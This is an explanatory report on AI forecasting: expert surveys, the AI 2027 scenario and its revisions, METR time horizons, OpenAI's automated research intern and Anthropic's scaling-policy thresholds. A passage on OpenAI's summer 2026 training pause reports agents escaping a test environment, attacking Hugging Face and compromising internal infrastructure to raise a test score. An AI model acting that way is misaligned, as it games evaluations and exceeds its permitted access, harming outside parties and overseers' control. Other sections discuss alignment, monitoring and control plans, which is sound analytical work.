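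In an older contest, held in 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. But most pandemic experts have no special insight into AI, so the overall result is weak evidence of how well either group forecasts AI.

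The best benchmark forecasts came from a less prestigious group. Epoch AI describes a survey of 421 people who responded through a newsletter and social media. Most of those who had worked in AI had five years' experience or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. They were also nearly right on a set of machine learning research tasks, but too low on computer use (they forecast 60%, and the result was 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62%, and the result was 82%).

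Within this group, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did just as well as the others, so the results don't show that people who expect AGI soon understand AI better. The group also started from a higher figure for FrontierMath, because the survey gave its members a score of 24%, from OpenAI's o3 model, whereas LEAP gave 19%.

### Dates that were too early, and forecasts that held

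Heads of AI companies have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The predictions the site marks as missed include Anthropic's Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

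One in five is a poor record, but the site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be typical. The size of the error also matters. Todd estimates that developments company leaders expected within six months have usually taken six to 18 months. Their forecasts were therefore usually up to a year too early, whereas the researchers' median forecast for a major mathematics problem appears to be about 28 years too late.

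The fifth prediction was Geoffrey Hinton's remark in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The site counts it as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes the advice about training, but the software could still have been better than radiologists at reading scans, since a machine can surpass people at part of a job without replacing them.

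Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and so far it has had little. They deserve some credit because they also expected AI to improve quickly. But an economy seldom changes much in 18 months, so predicting a small effect was much safer than predicting a score on FrontierMath. The LEAP experts' jobs forecast will be a harder test. They expect American white-collar jobs to grow by only 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

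Forecasters also overestimated public concern. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. An analysis for Open Philanthropy had found broadly the same pattern in an earlier forecasting tournament. Forecasters there underestimated benchmark progress and, to some extent, overestimated economic indicators, though revenue has since been an exception to that pattern.

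### What benchmark questions leave out

A benchmark, like the bar exam, supplies all the facts needed to solve a problem, and somebody already knows how to mark the answer. Epoch AI warns that even benchmarks designed to resemble AI research have clean tasks with quick feedback, while a real project involves several jobs at once and millions of lines of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that researchers must manage unclear goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm helped.

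The same report describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Even in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose only to 18%. The forecasters evidently thought something other than the ability to do research projects would limit AI progress.

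Mathematicians made a similar objection before the autumn results. The Washington Post (2026) reported in June that mathematics also depends on taste and judgement, including in choosing which problems to work on. Lauren Williams of Harvard called it a misconception that mathematicians simply pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them.

But this kind of objection can also lead forecasters to underestimate the pace of progress. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas, which was one reason he gave AI so little chance of solving a Millennium problem. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small. It may be much wider in work where nobody can check the answer, and a high score on FrontierMath doesn't help measure it there.

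### All tasks, all occupations and the date of AGI

Forecast dates for human-level AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. AI Impacts asks some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about the full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the question about occupations has repeatedly drawn much later dates. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour.

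An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore can't come from a difference in what the machines can do. Respondents may have pictured something short and well defined when they read "task", and everything a nurse or a judge does in a year when they read "occupation". Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. Sarma and colleagues report that even different framings of a single definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

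The headline figure usually comes from the question about tasks. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledged that excluding the answers about occupations biased the 2022 figure. It also stated that the forecast assumed no major disruption to science, a condition people usually leave out when they quote the date.

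LEAP asked its own question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panel members predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

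In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. A footnote describes the event differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so people who quote the 2050 date may not agree on which event it refers to.

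The date also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Combining the medians, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%, which happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The overall median is therefore roughly 2057. (This treats the panel's medians as if they came from one person, so it is only approximate.)

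Other groups give much earlier dates, though for different events. In February 2026, about 2,000 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*. In November, the AI 2027 forecasters said they expected an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. AI could reach that point and still fall short of LEAP's definition if even one occupation remained too hard for it.

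LEAP's members have raised their estimates of AI's impact only slightly. On a ten-point scale where 8 means an impact like electricity's, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. During the spring survey, a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on a measure of how long a software task AI can complete, when the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Panel members gave their AGI dates four months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution.

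## AI 2027: a dated scenario that was scored and revised

The LEAP panel's estimates of AI's impact barely moved in a year. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, has by contrast moved its forecast dates by years at a time, first later and then earlier, and has explained each change in public. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a story that begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants and proceeds month by month in its later chapters. An invented company called OpenBrain automates its programming, then its research, and by the end of 2027 reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The story has two endings, one in which the leading companies race ahead and one in which they slow down.

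AI 2027 contains many numbers so that readers could check it later. In it, OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-1 using 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 required. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, scrapped the first version and started again. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and export controls on AI chips.

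### The most likely year and the median

To prevent a common misunderstanding, the forecasters explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI when they published the scenario, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Forecasts often have this shape because a project can run decades late but can't finish before today.

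*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives forecasts for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do all the programming of a company's best engineer, 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every engineer. It arrives in 2027 in the scenario, but Lifland's median forecast was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters together estimated 2033.

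### The METR time horizon

The forecasts initially relied on a measure from METR, the organisation whose trial found that early-2025 AI tools slowed programmers down. METR estimates how long software tasks take people, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. If a system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, its 50% time horizon is five hours. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because it requires the system to succeed 80% of the time. METR (2026) points out that a five-hour horizon does not mean AI can work alone for five hours, since AI usually finishes such tasks much faster than people do.

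The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the more recent trend is a doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

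Individual horizon estimates are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range is wide partly because METR was running out of tasks the model couldn't do. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. Still, METR's choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures.

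### From a trend to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model needs three main estimates: how fast the time horizon grows, how long a horizon is enough, and how much AI speeds up its own development. In March 2025 the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and they expected it to double every 4.5 months. If growth is steady, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon).

Jurkovic thought that a horizon of 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours, would be enough for a superhuman coder. That is 1,000 times 15 minutes, or about ten doublings, which take 45 months. Lifland thought AI would need to do jobs that take the best people six months. Because of how METR timed people, he equated this with a horizon of ten years, or 20,000 hours, on an extension of METR's tasks. That takes about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months. The table shows how the date changes with both assumptions.

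| Time for the horizon to double | If 250 hours is enough | If it takes 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | January 2031 | September 2034 |
| 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 3.5 months | February 2028 | December 2029 |
| 4.5 months at first, then 10% less each time | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The dates range over seven years, although every row starts from the same measurement. The last row uses an assumption to which Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. They reasoned that someone who can do a one-month job needs to learn little more to do a two-month job, so later doublings should come more easily. But the successive doubling times then add up to

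4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months,

however many doublings there are. The horizon would become infinite in December 2028, and a planner who was wrong about the required level by a factor of 80 would be only eight months out.

These dates leave out some smaller adjustments and AI's effect on research, which makes every date earlier. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists. Halfway to that point, the model should have used a factor of 1.87, but a programming error made it 3.06. They disclosed in December 2025 that the error had shifted the median by about nine months.

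Their other model started from a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. They estimated when AI would master these tasks, then added time for what the tasks left out, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's central estimates for these seven gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, including 5.5 months for any gaps they had missed.

### Criticism and the wrong graph

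*Comments on AI 2027* objects that this approach has a poor record, because people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they knew about. A reply argues that it was clearer with earlier benchmarks that mastering them would not be enough, but accepts that the example of chess is a warning.

The most detailed criticism came from the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main target was the accelerating curve, for which the forecasters had little evidence. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, describes running the forecasters' code with the probability of accelerating growth set to about zero, because the assumption looked suspicious. Lifland had already revised both models after earlier feedback, which delayed his medians by two years, to 2029 and 2030, but titotal thought most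 of the objections still applied.

titotal also pointed out that a graph the forecasters had shared didn't match a typical run of their own model. The forecasters agreed, apologised and dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, but they still thought theirs was the least bad model available. The mistake mattered because people were using the graph to check the forecast. By early 2026, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve they should have drawn. Someone using the published graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule when, on this measure, it was on time.

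### How 2025 compared with the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that AI advanced exactly as fast as in the scenario. They found that, overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%, one of the biggest misses. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading companies did in the scenario. AI also helped researchers less than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much it was helping at the start. Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about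 $20 billion, close to the predicted $18 billion, and AI assistants that order food or fill in spreadsheets struggled to attract users while coding agents spread quickly, as the forecasters had expected.

Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. Their 65% figure depends on averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Although the scenario was partly wrong, the result was useful because the predictions were specific enough to calculate a pace.

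### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the group replaced its old models with one that covers three stages, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The first stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than give up using AI for programming. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when the company would rather keep its AI and fire its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) comes later and is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

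The model first extends METR's trend to the level assumed for an AC, allowing for changes in computing power and staff and for help from AI along the way. After that, progress depends more on "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and less on programming, because researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments.

At Lifland's median settings, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031, five years later. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated, partly because the programming error had exaggerated that help. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power in experiments, and revised estimates each added a year. Only about 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The forecast therefore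 changed mainly because the forecasters had improved their model, and much less because of observed AI progress.

The new model was still very sensitive to its assumptions. Kokotajlo found that replacing accelerating growth with steady growth delayed the AC date by five years, to 2034. Assuming steady growth with doublings every four months, the date was 2030. Lifland continued to add time for unknown mistakes, which moved his own AC median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032.

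| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland 2030, Jurkovic 2028 |
| Winter 2025–26 | AC | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029, the others less |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the forecasters: likely in 2027 |
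| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

In the April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, after several new models kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon needed for an AC from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his AC forecast forward by about six months.

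By August the group wanted to depend less on METR's measure, because nobody knew what horizon an AC would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that it made them twice as fast, that the gain above 1 would double every five months, and that an AC would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

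5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

and ends in May 2028. Forecasts based on time horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates. The estimate of current speed is the weak point, since METR's own trials had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 (which METR thought too low), while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

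The estimate is rough. It varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

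Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

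Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of dating an SAR. Extending recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was automated by AI gave late 2027, and extending staff members' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These methods rely heavily on information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

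### Longer forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on a podcast later that month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They mainly disagree about what happens if AI improves AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks each improvement would probably lead to a larger one. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this would continue for long.

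Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a broader milestone than an SAR, so the two forecasters may disagree by less than the 13 years between 2027 and 2040. Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Data on everyday work also support a longer wait. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's 80% horizon for the same models. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work lags by a fixed factor and horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.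 But AI could still speed up research greatly by doing many shorter tasks, so these figures don't contradict METR's estimate.

Others have moved towards shorter forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and defends that date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, would put superintelligence less than a year away.

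### Honest updating or a loose model

The revisions look like honest forecasting because the forecasters published their reasons, disclosed their errors and moved their dates both earlier and later. If every revision had moved the dates earlier, critics could fairly have asked why the forecasters hadn't anticipated the shift. Their ranges were also wide. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

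The size of the latest change is harder to defend. In August Lifland's median for an AC was January 2030. Three months later he thought an SAR, which is harder to achieve, would probably arrive in 2027. He changed his forecast mostly because of one report, much of which was redacted. A planner who has to choose a single date can't rely on a model whose dates move by more than two years in three months.

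The 4% figure also counts against the model, though not decisively. If someone had trusted the model as much as a rival that gave the speed-up a 20% chance, then after seeing the speed-up they should favor the rival by five to one, leaving the model with a probability of about 17%. But this calculation assumes METR's central estimate is correct. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, the AI-driven speed-up is only about 1.3, and the evidence against the August model is much weaker.

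The model is more useful for showing which measurements should change a plan. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it fails either when superintelligence arrives that year or when it doesn't. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the forecasters are calling for a slowdown. If they get one, a missed date would not refute them, just as missing their 1998 date did not refute the fusion planners. If there is no slowdown and later measurements put the AI-driven speed-up nearer 1.3, the August dates would again look more reasonable. A speed-up that kept growing through 2027 would make Erdil's 2040 date much harder to defend.

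## Company plans: OpenAI's target dates and Anthropic's capability thresholds

AI 2027 forecasts when AI companies will automate their own research. The companies have plans for this too. OpenAI has set target dates, while Anthropic relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger a pre-agreed action whenever AI reaches them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its first research target, and in November, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

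### Four years to align superintelligence

One of OpenAI's earlier target dates was for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. Alignment means getting AI to follow human intent. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and chose its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to lead the work.

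The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Other AI systems would help people judge work that was too hard to judge alone. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

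OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. It also said a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. This test is vague, but it lets people outside the company judge whether OpenAI has succeeded.

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and gave its work to others. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Outsiders couldn't check whether the team ever received its 20%, because only OpenAI could see how it allocated its chips.

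The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI looks very likely to miss the target. In September 2026 it admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. However, the planned effort ended too early to show whether the date had been realistic, as happened with the fusion plan of 1976.

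### An intern by September 2026

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips most used for AI), and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might totally fail to meet these goals.

"Intern" suggests someone junior who works under supervision, but the word doesn't define a test for whether the goal has been met. By March 2026 the goal was a little more specific. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

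On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition still specified a few days, as it had in March, but "under human direction" had replaced "autonomous", and the tasks were now "well-defined". This may be less of a retreat than it looks, since real interns also work under direction. The bigger problem is that the definition sets no required success rate, so a system could meet it whether it finished one in ten of the longer tasks or nine in ten.

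### What OpenAI measured

By OpenAI's most quoted figure, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. OpenAI counted eight hours as a workday, so the agents ran for 3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours per human workday, or about one agent running nonstop for each researcher.

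This measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Kahn's article describes it as more than three days of research output, which OpenAI did not claim. An agent might spend an hour on something that a person could do in five minutes, or the other way round. The number therefore doesn't show that the agents did the work of three additional researchers, although Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound that way. Use was very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

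Other figures have similar problems. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power. Fewer of them were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. This suggests the agents are good at fixing problems with internal software, which is useful but only a small part of an intern's work.

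The success rates are closer to the definition. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. The success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, a person had to step in at least once. The definition mentions longer tasks, of a few days, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

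OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents clearly succeed at 40 and clearly fail at 20, and the outcomes of the other 40 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. OpenAI may have had far fewer uncertain cases, but readers need to know how many there were to judge how far to trust the rates.

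According to new figures in November, agents were finishing 46% of the research tasks that take people two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that they did this without human help and that results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

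Two months after OpenAI announced its intern, agents working alone still failed to finish more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. This is consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows human direction. But a reader who imagined an AI that could work alone for several days would have badly misunderstood what OpenAI had achieved.

### When the company marks its own work

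Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, then measured and graded the results. The genome project's leaders also announced their own success, but they had published their accuracy standard and main exclusions five years earlier, and anyone could download the sequence. It was also easy to check whether DARPA's robots had reached the finish line.

OpenAI can reasonably say in its defence that only it has the data. It also published unfavourable results, such as the rate of human intervention, called its measurements preliminary, and was open about their limits. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The usage figures covered most but not all of the agents' work. The amount of code people write is easy to count, but nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress.

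OpenAI also warned that research as a whole would probably speed up by less than these figures, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. If agents made 80% of a project's work ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the project would take 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

An outsider may learn little when OpenAI announces that it has met a milestone it grades itself. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the system deserves to be called an intern. If OpenAI would announce success 95% of the time when the system deserves the name and 60% of the time when it doesn't, the announcement raises the outsider's confidence only to 61%. A pass from an independent examiner who passed 95% of deserving systems and 10% of undeserving ones would raise it to 90%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the detailed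 figures are more informative than the announcement.

The second goal has the same weakness so far. OpenAI describes the automated researcher planned for March 2028 as working under human supervision. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, but doesn't specify how much less. OpenAI still has 15 months to publish a passing standard and let someone outside the company judge whether the system meets it.

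### The training pause of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. It restored the service with many more restrictions, but for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release.

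A second restriction followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities under OpenAI's safety framework. Researchers could now run Astra only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

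Forecasts that extend a trend in capability don't account for this kind of delay. The calculation based on METR's time horizon, for example, uses a doubling time and a target level but has no term for a company pausing its own training. This pause was short, and OpenAI still announced its intern on schedule, but later pauses may be longer. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are that they can monitor their models, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI has also said it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. The March 2028 date therefore depends on meeting that condition, and OpenAI has not said how likely it thinks that is.

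### A threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It sets four thresholds but gives no dates for reaching them. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems. The fourth concerns automated research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security, though for now Anthropic applies it only to research on AI.

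AI can reach this threshold in two ways. One is to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires two things. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

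Doubling has a precise meaning here. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Progress at twice that rate packs two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year.

Researchers who became twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, since they might still have to wait for chips.

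In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using fixed tests to decide whether its models had reached a capability threshold, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. Instead, it had to make a case that its models were still far enough below each threshold, which became harder as the models improved. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it could rule out its AI research threshold only with assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, its best tests based on research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top to be told apart, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reporting for METR, an outside tester, also say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

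For this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, and test its models systematically for misalignment. It also plans to become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. It must publish regular risk reports. Once a model has reached the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller version of any report that Anthropic redacts heavily.

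Anthropic may continue development after reaching the threshold, but it has promised to delay in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all its leading competitors can make such a case and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. In its policy, Anthropic also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, but it does not commit to adopting them on its own.

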